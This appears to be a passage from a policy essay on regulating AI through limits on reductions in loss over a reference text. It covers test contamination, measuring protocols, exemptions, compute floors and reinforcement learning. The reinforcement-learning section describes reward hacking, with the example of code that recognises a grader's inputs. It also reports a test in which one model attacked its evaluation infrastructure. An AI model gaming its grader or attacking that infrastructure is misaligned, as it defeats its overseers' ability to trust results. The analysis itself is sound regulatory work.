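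Reference data also becomes harder to keep secret the more it is used. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) relies on a dataset whose creator kept it off the web until its formal release, which gives reasonable but not complete confidence that the tested models had not trained on it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that even access-controlled test sets can enter training indirectly, for example through large data collections or distillation from another model. Each time an examiner runs a secret text on a developer's computers, the developer could record it, unless the two sides can keep the data and the model secret from each other.

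As a compromise, the examiner could draw two samples from the same pool of documents, publish one and keep the other secret. Developers could use the public sample to forecast and monitor their loss, and the examiner would use the secret one for the official figure. An untampered model should score nearly the same on both. A much lower loss on the public sample would suggest that the model had memorised it, and a much higher loss would suggest that the developer had deliberately degraded the model's performance on it. After each inspection, the examiner could publish the secret sample and draw a new one. This would work only while the pool stayed secret and had enough documents left.

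The pool would eventually become outdated too, as new subjects and programming languages appear and old documents spread across the web in copies and quotations. An examiner might prefer to collect new documents every year, because text written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. But the new text may be easier or harder to predict than the old text, so a change in the score could come from either the model or the documents.

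Statisticians handle a similar problem in price indices by measuring old and new baskets of goods in the same period. An examiner could likewise measure one model on the old and new texts and use the difference as a correction, but the correction could depend heavily on the model. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss 0.02 nats lower on the SlimPajama corpus than on the RefinedWeb corpus, while for a model trained on the Pile the gap was 0.28 nats. A correction based on the first model would be wrong by 0.26 nats for the second, about five times the reduction from a tenfold increase in Chinchilla's compute. Successive samples from the same kinds of source would differ less than those two corpora do, but an examiner would still need to measure several models trained on different data and allow a margin for the differences between their corrections.

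### The measuring protocol

After choosing a text, the parties would have to specify how to run the model on it. They would need to measure the loss in bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers. If a token averages four bytes, a limit of 0.05 nats per token equals about 0.018 bits per byte.

Bits per byte leaves a small error because a tokenizer can often divide the same word in several ways. A model might give some probability to "raining" as one token and some to "rain" followed by "ing". The standard calculation counts only the division that the tokenizer actually produces, so it slightly overstates the loss. Magnusson and colleagues cite research that typically puts the overstatement below 0.5 per cent. That is negligible for most purposes, but 0.5 per cent of Chinchilla's loss is 0.01 nats, a fifth of the reduction from ten times the compute. They therefore prefer to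 compare models that share a vocabulary, but a law could hardly require every developer to use the same one.

The protocol also has to fix how much preceding text the model can use, because more context generally makes the next token easier to predict. If a document is too long to process at once, the examiner can cut it into separate blocks. This takes little compute, but the first tokens of every block then have almost no context. A sliding window avoids this. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) uses a version in which the model predicts each token from the K tokens before it, or from all the preceding tokens if there are fewer than K. This takes much more compute because the model has to process the same text repeatedly. Either method would work for a regulator, but switching between them would change the measured loss even if the model stayed the same.

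The model should process each document separately. Developers often join several documents to fill the context, and a model can then use the subject or style of one document to predict the next. Magnusson and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that joining documents made a sample's random error less predictable.

For the same reason, the examiner should give the model no instructions, worked examples, search results or retrieved documents. A search tool that found a copy of the reference text could bring the loss close to zero without any training. Excluding retrieval limits the test to what the weights contain, so the law would regulate the model and not the complete product. The test would understate the ability of a model designed to look facts up instead of storing them.

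Developers train chat models to answer users, often with special markers around each message, so a chat model may have a higher loss on ordinary documents than the base model it came from. Putting each document inside a chat message would make the measured loss depend on the developer's chat format. It is simpler to score every model on plain text without chat markers and to measure the base checkpoint as well. If the law counts the reduction to the lowest loss reached, a rise in loss during chat training does not change the total.

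The examiner also needs the model's full probabilities, before any software removes unlikely tokens or sharpens the distribution to produce better answers. If either adjustment gave zero probability to a token that occurred in the text, the loss would be infinite. A developer could also raise the loss slightly by making the model's predictions less confident, then undo the change after the inspection. An examiner could guard against that by trying several levels of confidence and recording the lowest loss.

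### Where perplexity misleads on long texts

Average loss on long documents is a poor measure of how well a model uses them, though a long context window seems to call for including them in the reference data. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compares three models designed for long contexts on perplexity and tasks such as answering questions and summarising. The perplexity rankings mostly did not match the task rankings. LLaMA2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to that of the long-context models.

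Nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. Suppose only one token in a hundred depends on something many pages earlier, such as the name of a character or the result of a calculation. If a model learned to use that information and its loss on those tokens fell from 4 nats to 1, the average loss would fall by only 0.03 nats.

Perplexity does reveal complete failure. In *Giraffe* (2023), it rose sharply once a text exceeded the length a model could process. Below that length, it was less sensitive than a retrieval task to gradual loss of long-context ability, and the two measures ranked the models differently. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) describes a similar problem with arithmetic. A technique for extending the context of Llama-2-7B reduced its perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 100 to 4.39, but this did not necessarily mean the model could reason over the longer context.

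*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts correlates strongly with performance on short tasks, but that three research teams found no such relation for long texts. It also describes LongPPL, which Fang and colleagues developed to address this. LongPPL calculates perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant context, and its scores correlated well with performance on long tasks.

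A regulator could adopt a similar measure alongside the ordinary one, with a separate limit. In the example with one dependent token in a hundred, the measured fall would be 3 nats instead of 0.03. But someone would have to decide which tokens depend on distant text, presumably by checking how much a reference model's predictions improve with the longer context. The parties would have to agree on that model as well as on the text, and replace the model when it became too weak to detect the connections that newer models use.

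## Whether lower loss means a more capable or more dangerous model

A limit on loss reduction makes sense only if models with lower loss are more capable and more capable models are more dangerous. Researchers have often tested the link between loss and capability, usually by comparing loss with scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Their studies do not measure danger, which also depends on what a model is good at, how reliably it refuses harmful requests and who can use it.

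### Evidence that loss tracks ability

Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and shared the same design, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese training text. The researchers tested them on 12 datasets, including general knowledge, reading comprehension, exam questions and mathematical word problems. When they plotted scores against training loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. At a loss of about 2.00, for example, models of two different sizes had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. A regulator who knew the loss of such a model would learn little more about its abilities from its size or the amount of training data.

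On TriviaQA, the correlation between loss and score was −0.99, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. It was weaker on harder tests, at −0.90 for the MMLU exam and −0.87 for GSM8K, a set of word problems.

Du and colleagues kept the training data and design fixed, but rival developers use different data and designs. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models that differed in both. It measured loss on recent web pages, Python code and mathematical papers, using bits per character so that the choice of tokenizer would not affect the measurement. Average loss had a correlation of −0.93 with average score on 12 benchmarks, and a straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. If those errors are independent, the difference between the scores of two models with the same loss has a standard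 deviation of about 4.4 points.

The correlation was much weaker when the text used to measure loss did not match the ability being tested, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation because the models had probably seen test questions during pre-training. Those models scored higher than their loss predicted, so the loss may have reflected their ability better than the scores did. The study covered only base models, because fine-tuned models no longer predict arbitrary text well. A regulator would also have to consider the fine-tuned versions that people use.

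Studies from 2026 mostly support the relation between lower loss and greater capability under controlled conditions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fell on one curve of loss against ability. But the small models would have scored close to chance on hard tasks such as programming, so the study measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. For those tasks, it shows only that one loss predicts another. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports a nearly linear relation between loss and performance, but it measures loss on the benchmarks themselves, which is more closely tied to performance than loss on a general reference text would be.

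*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a baseline model with seven that had lower loss. All seven beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0 per cent on five benchmarks, although their ranking by loss did not exactly match their ranking by accuracy.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume that models with equal perplexity have equal abilities if their pre-training data is the same. They call this a "perplexity-capability correspondence" and base it on experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. The condition about data matters because two of the models in those experiments had the same average loss on general text but very different losses on exam answers. Loss is therefore most informative for comparing models that one developer trained on the same data. It is less informative for comparing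 rival developers' models, or one developer's successive models if the data has changed.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

The relation between loss and ability is not always gradual. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Du and colleagues restated the definition in terms of loss:

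score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is a threshold, and f rises as the loss L falls. In the paper's experiments, scores on MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. Scores on easier tests improved from the start.

Some researchers argue that such thresholds come from the scoring method, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong even if the model is getting closer. Du and colleagues therefore also tracked the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. Both can improve gradually, but both showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved a little before the threshold, but only to the level a model gets by giving all four options equal probability.

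If thresholds like this are common, a law that adds up loss reductions treats very different changes as equal. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a fall from 2.6 to 2.4 would have left exam scores at chance, while a fall from 2.2 to 2.0 would have raised them. This supports a limit on how low the loss may go rather than on how far it has fallen. But the 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and tokenizer. They also stress that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss, so a regulator could not use their curve to find the loss at which a dangerous ability will first appear.

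Small falls in loss can matter because many tasks require a long sequence of correct tokens. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the total loss on that answer. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and the model's loss on it is 0.05 nats per token. The total loss is 5 nats, so the model writes that answer 0.7 per cent of the time. If the loss falls to 0.02 nats per token, the total is 2 nats and the probability rises to 13.5 per cent, about 20 times as high.

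A model can also have a low average loss despite making a decisive mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a common type of model copies some sufficiently long string of zeros and ones correctly and with near certainty, there is another string that it copies wrongly with a loss close to zero. For example, a model might copy a thousand zeros perfectly but fail when the last digit is changed to a one. If it gives the correct digit a probability of 1 per cent, the error adds less than 0.005 nats to the average loss.

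### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Liu, Xie and colleagues showed early on, in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), that loss does not fully determine ability. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained one model normally and another with an additional objective designed to make it worse at later tasks. A third model, the "lookup table", was hypothetical and predicted exactly the true probabilities.

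| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

In these tasks, a small classifier trained on the model's internal representations had to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. The lookup table had the best possible loss but the worst results on them. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to flatness, meaning how little a model's loss changes when its weights change slightly. Flatter models did better on later tasks, and ordinary training tends to produce them.

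Du and colleagues replied that results like these apply to models near the lowest possible loss, and that large language models were still far from it. They also said the results apply to models that researchers train further for a task rather than simply prompt. Both points have weakened since 2024. If the estimate that about 93 per cent of Kimi-K2-Base's loss is irreducible is right, the best models are now fairly close to the lowest possible loss. Developers also rely heavily on post-training, so how well a base model responds to further training matters more.

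More recently, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of mismatch in language models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, they varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest loss of the values they tried. A setting of 0.3 gave a higher loss but better average results after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems. But a four-billion-parameter model trained on less data per parameter did best on both measures at the same setting.

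Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which lowers the loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained with no reduction in learning rate, or a moderate one, had higher loss but often did as well or better after fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested methods that favour flatter solutions in more than 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments. In one comparison, one of these methods reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 per cent. The paper also cites earlier work in which longer pre-training kept lowering the loss but eventually made the model worse after post-training.

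A model's design can have a similar effect. *SMELT* (2026) examines models that pass data through the same layers repeatedly. These models had lower loss than ordinary ones, and their benchmark scores were higher than that loss predicted, by a margin that grew with model size. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a model with 64 wide layers to one with 256 narrow layers. The wider model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on later tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that architecture made little difference to how loss carries over, but they could test only existing designs, so a new one could still make a loss limit more lenient than its drafters intended.

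Most of these differences are small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, so an examiner could confidently use loss to tell those two apart. But a limit near the frontier would depend on differences of a few hundredths of a nat, and a developer's choice of settings or architecture could reverse rankings that close.

### Forecasting particular abilities

Predicting a specific skill is harder than predicting an average score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores either got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or varied too much to show a clear pattern.

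Loss may still be informative about those 61 per cent of tasks, because a sudden jump can depend on loss even if nobody can forecast it from weaker models. Some trends are also hard to see when the models cover a narrow range of losses. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while a set with a wider range showed improvement. The finding still means that a regulator could not assume, without testing, that a particular dangerous skill follows a reliable curve.

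The choice of reference text could also reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho used CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, to compare models trained on the web corpus C4 with models trained on another corpus, RedPajama. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored better when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages.

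### Updates that lower loss without adding much risk

Even if loss tracked ability perfectly, a lower loss could reflect a harmless ability. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general model on its clinical notes. The model learns the staff's abbreviations and the order in which they record symptoms and medicines. If clinical notes make up 5 per cent of the reference data and the loss on them falls from 2.4 to 1.6 nats, the average loss falls by 0.04 nats, as long as the loss on the other data stays the same. Quadrupling Chinchilla's compute would reduce the loss by roughly the same amount. If the reference data contained no clinical notes, the average might not fall and could easily rise.

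Training a model in a language that few models handle well can lower loss even more. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model built mainly for Tamil. Its loss on held-out documents fell from 2.080 to 1.903 during the final stage of training. The scaling-law estimates for Chinchilla imply that even a hundredfold increase in compute would lower loss by less, although the texts and tokenizers differ too much for an exact comparison. Most of what such a model learns about Tamil grammar and vocabulary helps it do for Tamil speakers what other models already do for English speakers.

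Learning a format is a less clear case. A model that learns to put a single letter after the word "Answer" will predict exam papers better without knowing any more about the subject. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) examines how much information it takes to get strong performance from a model before and after post-training. After post-training, about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) were enough, and more added little. This suggests that much of the ability was already in the base model and post-training made it easier to use.

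But post-training also raised the mathematics score of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. Part of that gain may come from practising for the test, because the post-training data included training examples for it. Making an existing ability easier to use can also add some risk, since people will need less technical skill to misuse the model.

Correcting overconfidence can lower loss without changing a single answer. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers questions with two options, always with the same confidence. If c is its confidence and a is the share of questions it gets right, its loss is

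L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Suppose the model is right 80 per cent of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Its loss is 0.93 nats. If the developer lowers that probability to 0.80, the loss falls to 0.50 nats, yet the model gives the same answers and still gets 80 per cent right.

The developer can make this correction by dividing the model's raw scores for the options by 3.3 before converting them into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes their order. With three options, dividing the scores by 2 would turn probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

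Overconfidence can also hide an improvement in accuracy. If a better model still gave every chosen answer a probability of 0.99, it would have to get more than 89 per cent right to have a lower loss than the corrected model, which gets 80 per cent right.

Compression can raise a model's loss considerably, so repairing a compressed model can produce a large fall in loss. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that quantisation raised one small model's perplexity by 48 per cent, equivalent to a loss increase of 0.39 nats. Retraining that reversed this increase would look like a large advance, although the model would be no better than it was before compression.

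The study also found that two models with the same rise in perplexity differed twelvefold in the share of rare-word definitions they could no longer give, although across nine compressed models a larger rise generally went with more lost definitions. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) similarly found that, for financial models, perplexity on Wikipedia text correctly ranked compression methods by how much they damaged performance on classification, but not on numerical questions. Loss may therefore show that a repair has worked in general without showing which abilities have returned.

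Very small models, whose losses fall furthest, probably carry the least risk. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 million parameters in under an hour on one graphics chip. Models of that size are far too weak to help an attacker.

### Risky changes that a loss test misses

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, but removing dangerous knowledge raises it. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget how to handle dangerous viruses, and its loss on virology papers rises from 1.8 to 2.6. The model has become worse, as the higher loss suggests, but it has also become safer. A law that counted only reductions in loss would not burden this work, but a law that counted any change in behaviour, as Pacchiardi and colleagues' measure does, might burden it.

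A problem arises if someone restores the knowledge. If an outsider downloads the weights and trains the model until its loss on virology papers is 1.9, the risk returns almost completely. A rule that measures from a fixed starting loss to the lowest loss ever reached would count no further reduction, because the original model had already reached 1.8. The same feature that exempts routine maintenance would exempt this update. A rule that measures from the published model's loss would count a reduction of 0.7 nats on these papers.

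A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards so that it complies with requests it used to refuse, while its loss on ordinary text hardly changes. The weights may already have contained the knowledge needed to answer those requests. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's reasoning without lowering its loss on general text.

The table compares likely changes in loss with likely changes in risk. The risk column is a judgement about typical cases, so a particular model could differ.

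| Change to the model | Loss on reference data | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hospital notes | Falls on clinical text; may rise elsewhere | Little change |
| Training in a small language | Falls on text in that language | Little change |
| Learning a format | Falls if the reference data uses the format | Little change or a small rise |
| Correcting overconfidence | Falls | Almost no change |
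| Repairing a compressed model | Falls towards the original level | Returns towards the original level |
| Training a very small model | Falls by several nats | Almost no change |
| Removing hazardous knowledge | Rises on hazardous text | Falls |
| Restoring hazardous knowledge | Falls on hazardous text | Rises |
| Weakening safeguards | Little change | Rises |
| Choosing settings that make a model easier to improve | May be higher | Can rise after fine-tuning |

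### Exemptions

A legislature could handle some of the harmless cases by specifying how examiners measure loss, without asking about the developer's purpose. Overconfidence is the simplest to handle, because an examiner who records the lowest loss over several confidence levels would see no change when a developer rescaled the scores. In the two-option example, the official loss would already have been 0.50 nats before the correction.

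For compressed models, the examiner could exempt training that only recovers what compression lost, by counting only reductions below the original model's lowest loss. Someone who downloaded a compressed model might not have the original, so the regulator would need a register of the losses of published models. But the exemption would also cover training that restores hazardous knowledge removed from a model, since that too returns the model towards a loss it had before. The law would have to exclude hazardous text from the exemption, and the examiner would have to measure loss on that text separately, counting reductions from the published version's loss.

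Hospital notes and small languages are harder cases, because the model does reach a lower loss than before. An exemption for medical work would require deciding what counts as medical. Training on virology papers could help a hospital laboratory or a person planning an attack, and a developer has an obvious reason to call it medical research. An exemption for Tamil would cover Tamil text on any subject, including chemistry and hacking.

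A drafter could instead rely on measurements and exempt an update if it lowered the loss by no more than 0.01 nats on any text outside an approved category, such as clinical notes. The hospital could then train its model freely as long as the loss on general web text, code and other unapproved material stayed within that limit. This test is more objective than asking why the developer trained the model. A developer could still get around it by letting the loss on other texts rise temporarily, or by improving abilities that none of those texts measures. The exemption would also have to carry the running total of loss reductions over from one update to the next.

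### Hazard-specific reference data

The exemptions become less important if the law measures loss only on texts closely related to the dangers it is meant to prevent. Huang and colleagues' results support this approach, since loss predicted ability better when the text matched the task. If the texts were about virology, for example, a hospital's model might show a reduction only as far as the hospital's notes overlapped with them, and a model that learned ordinary Tamil would show little or none.

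*SuperValid* (2026) connects loss with ability in a chosen field. It creates a validation text for each field, measures models' average loss on it, and fits an S-shaped curve to models whose benchmark scores are known. The curve starts at the score expected from guessing and can rise to 100 per cent, with a separate midpoint and steepness for each field. A regulator could use the curve to convert a measured loss into a predicted score and set the legal limit on that score.

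An S-shaped curve also shows why the same fall in loss can have very different effects. Suppose guessing gives 25 per cent, the midpoint is at 2.0 nats, and

score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(10(L − 2.0)))

The predicted score rises by less than 1 percentage point when the loss falls from 2.5 to 2.4, but from 53 to 72 per cent when the loss falls from 2.05 to 1.95. A limit based on predicted scores would focus on the range where ability changes quickly. But the regulator would need enough weaker and stronger models to locate that range, and a curve fitted to models trained on one kind of data might not apply to a developer's models trained on another.

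Measuring loss on specialised text does not guarantee that it will closely track capability either. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that larger models, more data and more compute lowered pre-training loss, while performance varied substantially between chemical tasks. The paper recommends periodically testing models on a small set of examples from the target task. For a dangerous skill, that would require the capability tests that a loss limit was supposed to replace, and those tests would have to be kept secure.

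An average can also hide improvements on the few passages that matter most, such as the steps in a virology paper that an attacker would need. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) questions whether average loss is enough to predict performance on every task, and instead trains a model to forecast accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and from earlier scores. An examiner could similarly keep the loss on each passage and give more weight to the dangerous ones, although experts would have to judge the weights, which would themselves be sensitive.

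Loss on hazard-specific data is a better measure of what a model knows about a hazard, but it doesn't measure safeguards. A model can predict a virology paper equally well whether or not it refuses to help someone use the contents. A law meant to cover the removal of safeguards would need a direct test of how the model responds to harmful requests.

### A minimum amount of compute

A minimum compute size, such as MIRI's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP, would exempt small academic experiments from a loss test. One H100 chip running for an hour at its full theoretical speed performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Lourie, Cho and colleagues needed 256 settings at each model size to get an accurate scaling law, and 256 of these one-hour runs would use less than a tenth of the minimum.

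The floor would also exempt many larger projects. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training a model with 2.5 billion parameters would reach the floor of 10²² FLOP only after about 670 billion tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of hospital notes takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the floor. Correcting a model's overconfidence would also be exempt because it takes almost no compute.

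However, dangerous updates can take just as little compute. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens of hazardous text would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the hospital's figure. Weakening a model's safeguards may take less. A floor that applied only to the latest update would exempt all of these updates, including ones that restore hazardous knowledge a developer had removed.

The law could instead add up all the compute in a model's history. It would then cover any update, however small, to a model that had taken more than 10²² FLOP to train. That would catch dangerous changes that take little compute, but it would also cover the hospital again whenever it started from a large public model. People who train small models from scratch would still be exempt, but people who modify large ones would lose the exemption that a floor on the latest update gives them. Neither floor depends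 on what the training data contains, so both treat hospital notes and hazardous text alike.

A workable rule would probably use both. Updates below the minimum would be exempt from the general loss test, but any published update of a model whose total compute was above the minimum would be tested separately on hazardous text. The hospital could be asked to run that test before publishing its model, but it would not need a license if the loss on hazardous text had not fallen. The developer of a small Tamil model would have no duties under either test.

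The drawback is that the law would depend on counting compute after all, so developers would have to keep FLOP records. Better algorithms would also gradually make the floor too high, so a regulator would have to lower it over time, and each reduction would bring more small projects under the law.

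## Reinforcement learning, which maximises reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), developers train a model to maximise the average reward that its own outputs receive. Reward has no fixed relation to loss on a reference text, so a loss test can miss improvements from RL.

### How a reward changes the weights

RL starts with a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems. For each prompt, the model samples several answers, often writing out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before the final result. A grader scores each answer. In mathematics, this can be a program that gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The software subtracts the average score for that prompt from each answer's score to get the answer's advantage. It then changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The changed model samples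 new answers, and the cycle repeats.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each of 48 prompts, so each batch contained 768 answers. Some chips only generated answers, while others calculated the updates and sent the new weights back.

The aim is to maximise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R]

Here θ stands for the weights and R for the reward. E is the average over all prompts and all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. If a problem has one correct answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, then J for that problem is 0.2.

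The software cannot differentiate the grader, which may be a separate program or a person. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem because the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. This gives

∇J = E[A × ∇ log p(answer)]

where A is the advantage and ∇ is the list of slopes for every weight. The software can estimate the right-hand side from a sample of answers, since it knows their scores and can differentiate their log-probabilities. As OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, explains, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the expected slope unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

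### Why the software's "loss" does not measure progress

Training software is built to minimise a number, so programmers give it a surrogate loss, whose slope at the current weights is the negative of the policy gradient:

surrogate = −(1/n) Σ Aᵢ log p(answerᵢ)

To maximise reward, developers minimise a quantity that looks like cross-entropy with a weight on each answer. It appears as "loss" in their logs, but it can fall while the model gets worse.

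Suppose the model samples two answers to a problem that has one correct answer. The first is correct and has a probability of 0.2, and the second is wrong and has a probability of 0.4. Their rewards are 1 and 0, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and the surrogate is

−½ × (0.5 ln 0.2 − 0.5 ln 0.4) = 0.17

If an update lowers the wrong answer's probability to 0.004 and the correct answer's to 0.1, the rest of the probability goes to other wrong answers. The surrogate falls to −0.80, but J also falls, from 0.2 to 0.1, because the model is half as likely to be right.

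The next batch has new answers and new advantages. If both answers are correct, or both are wrong, both advantages are zero and so is the surrogate. A model that is always right and one that is always wrong would therefore get the same value, and an examiner would learn nothing from adding up the surrogate's decreases over a run.

OpenAI says of the surrogate loss, "The loss function means nothing." An ordinary loss uses fixed data, whereas here the model being trained generates the data. The surrogate's slope also matches the policy gradient only at the weights that produced the answers. If the software keeps minimising the surrogate on the same batch, performance usually collapses.

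Newer methods limit how far each update can move the probabilities, but their surrogates are no more informative. The version that Khatri and colleagues started from multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. Before an update, every ratio is 1, so the surrogate equals the average advantage, which is always zero. A reference to "the loss that the developer minimises" would therefore be meaningless for RL, so a statute would have to specify the loss on the reference data.

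### Why reward is no substitute

A law could count increases in average reward instead of reductions in loss, since average reward measures performance. But the developer chooses the tasks and the grader, and both affect the average reward.

Changing the tasks can change the average reward without changing the model. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed a prompt from training once the model solved it at least 90 per cent of the time. If a model solves half of its prompts 95 per cent of the time and the other half 35 per cent of the time, its average reward is 0.65. Removing the easy half lowers the average to 0.35, although the weights are the same.

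Reward can also stay almost flat while a model improves at a hard task. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with chess puzzles in which the model gets a reward of 1 only if every move matches the solution. If a model's chance of finding each move rises from 10 to 30 per cent, its chance of solving a five-move puzzle rises from 0.001 to 0.24 per cent, so its average reward would still be almost zero.

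A model may also learn to exploit the grader. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI defines reward hacking as finding ways to get high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. For example, if a grader checks a program on ten known inputs, a model could write code that recognises those inputs and prints the expected results. The program would earn the maximum reward but fail on any other input.

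OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test for a similar kind of cheating. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of the simulated tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The test measured behaviour, not training reward, but a grader that checked only for success could have rewarded such an attack.

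Finally, the reward depends on how the software samples answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reports that one trained model solved 38 per cent of a set of mathematics problems when the software always chose the most probable token, and 26 per cent when it sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities.

### What happens to loss on ordinary text

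The first widely used form of RL for language models relied on human preferences. OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examined how this kind of training affects loss. It compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions that developers had trained on human preferences, measuring perplexity on nine bodies of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news and conversations with chat assistants.

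The preference-trained models consistently predicted the text worse than their base models did, even on chat data similar to what they had been trained on. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on the test domains did not remove the difference. Some of the difference may come from the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes RL, rather than from RL itself.

Li and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to the model concentrating probability on fewer tokens. When a preference-trained model predicted text it had written itself, it gave the most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Such a model is good at predicting its own answers but worse at predicting what people write. A loss test would therefore count this training as making the model worse, even if users found it far more useful.

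Later RL relied more on answers that a program can check. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, a version of R1 that went straight from pre-training to RL. Khatri and colleagues estimated that its RL took 100,000 H800 chip-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training for R1 took a quarter as much compute as pre-training, so estimates of the share differ considerably.

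RL with checked answers seems to disturb a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. For each subject, they trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by RL and some by supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They tested every version on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming.

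As the RL versions improved at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. The versions trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their old ability, especially when the new task was mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this is because RL only adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would hardly ever have written.

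Shenfeld and colleagues measured benchmark scores rather than loss on text, but if RL barely disturbs other abilities, it probably changes general reference loss only slightly. RL from human preferences appears to raise that loss. A rule that counts loss reductions would not count either effect as training.

### Better answers with a higher loss

The clearest evidence on RL and loss comes from Kwiatkowski and colleagues. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and DeepScaleR, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They measured loss on the correct answers by letting the model write its reasoning and then recording the probability it gave to the correct final answer.

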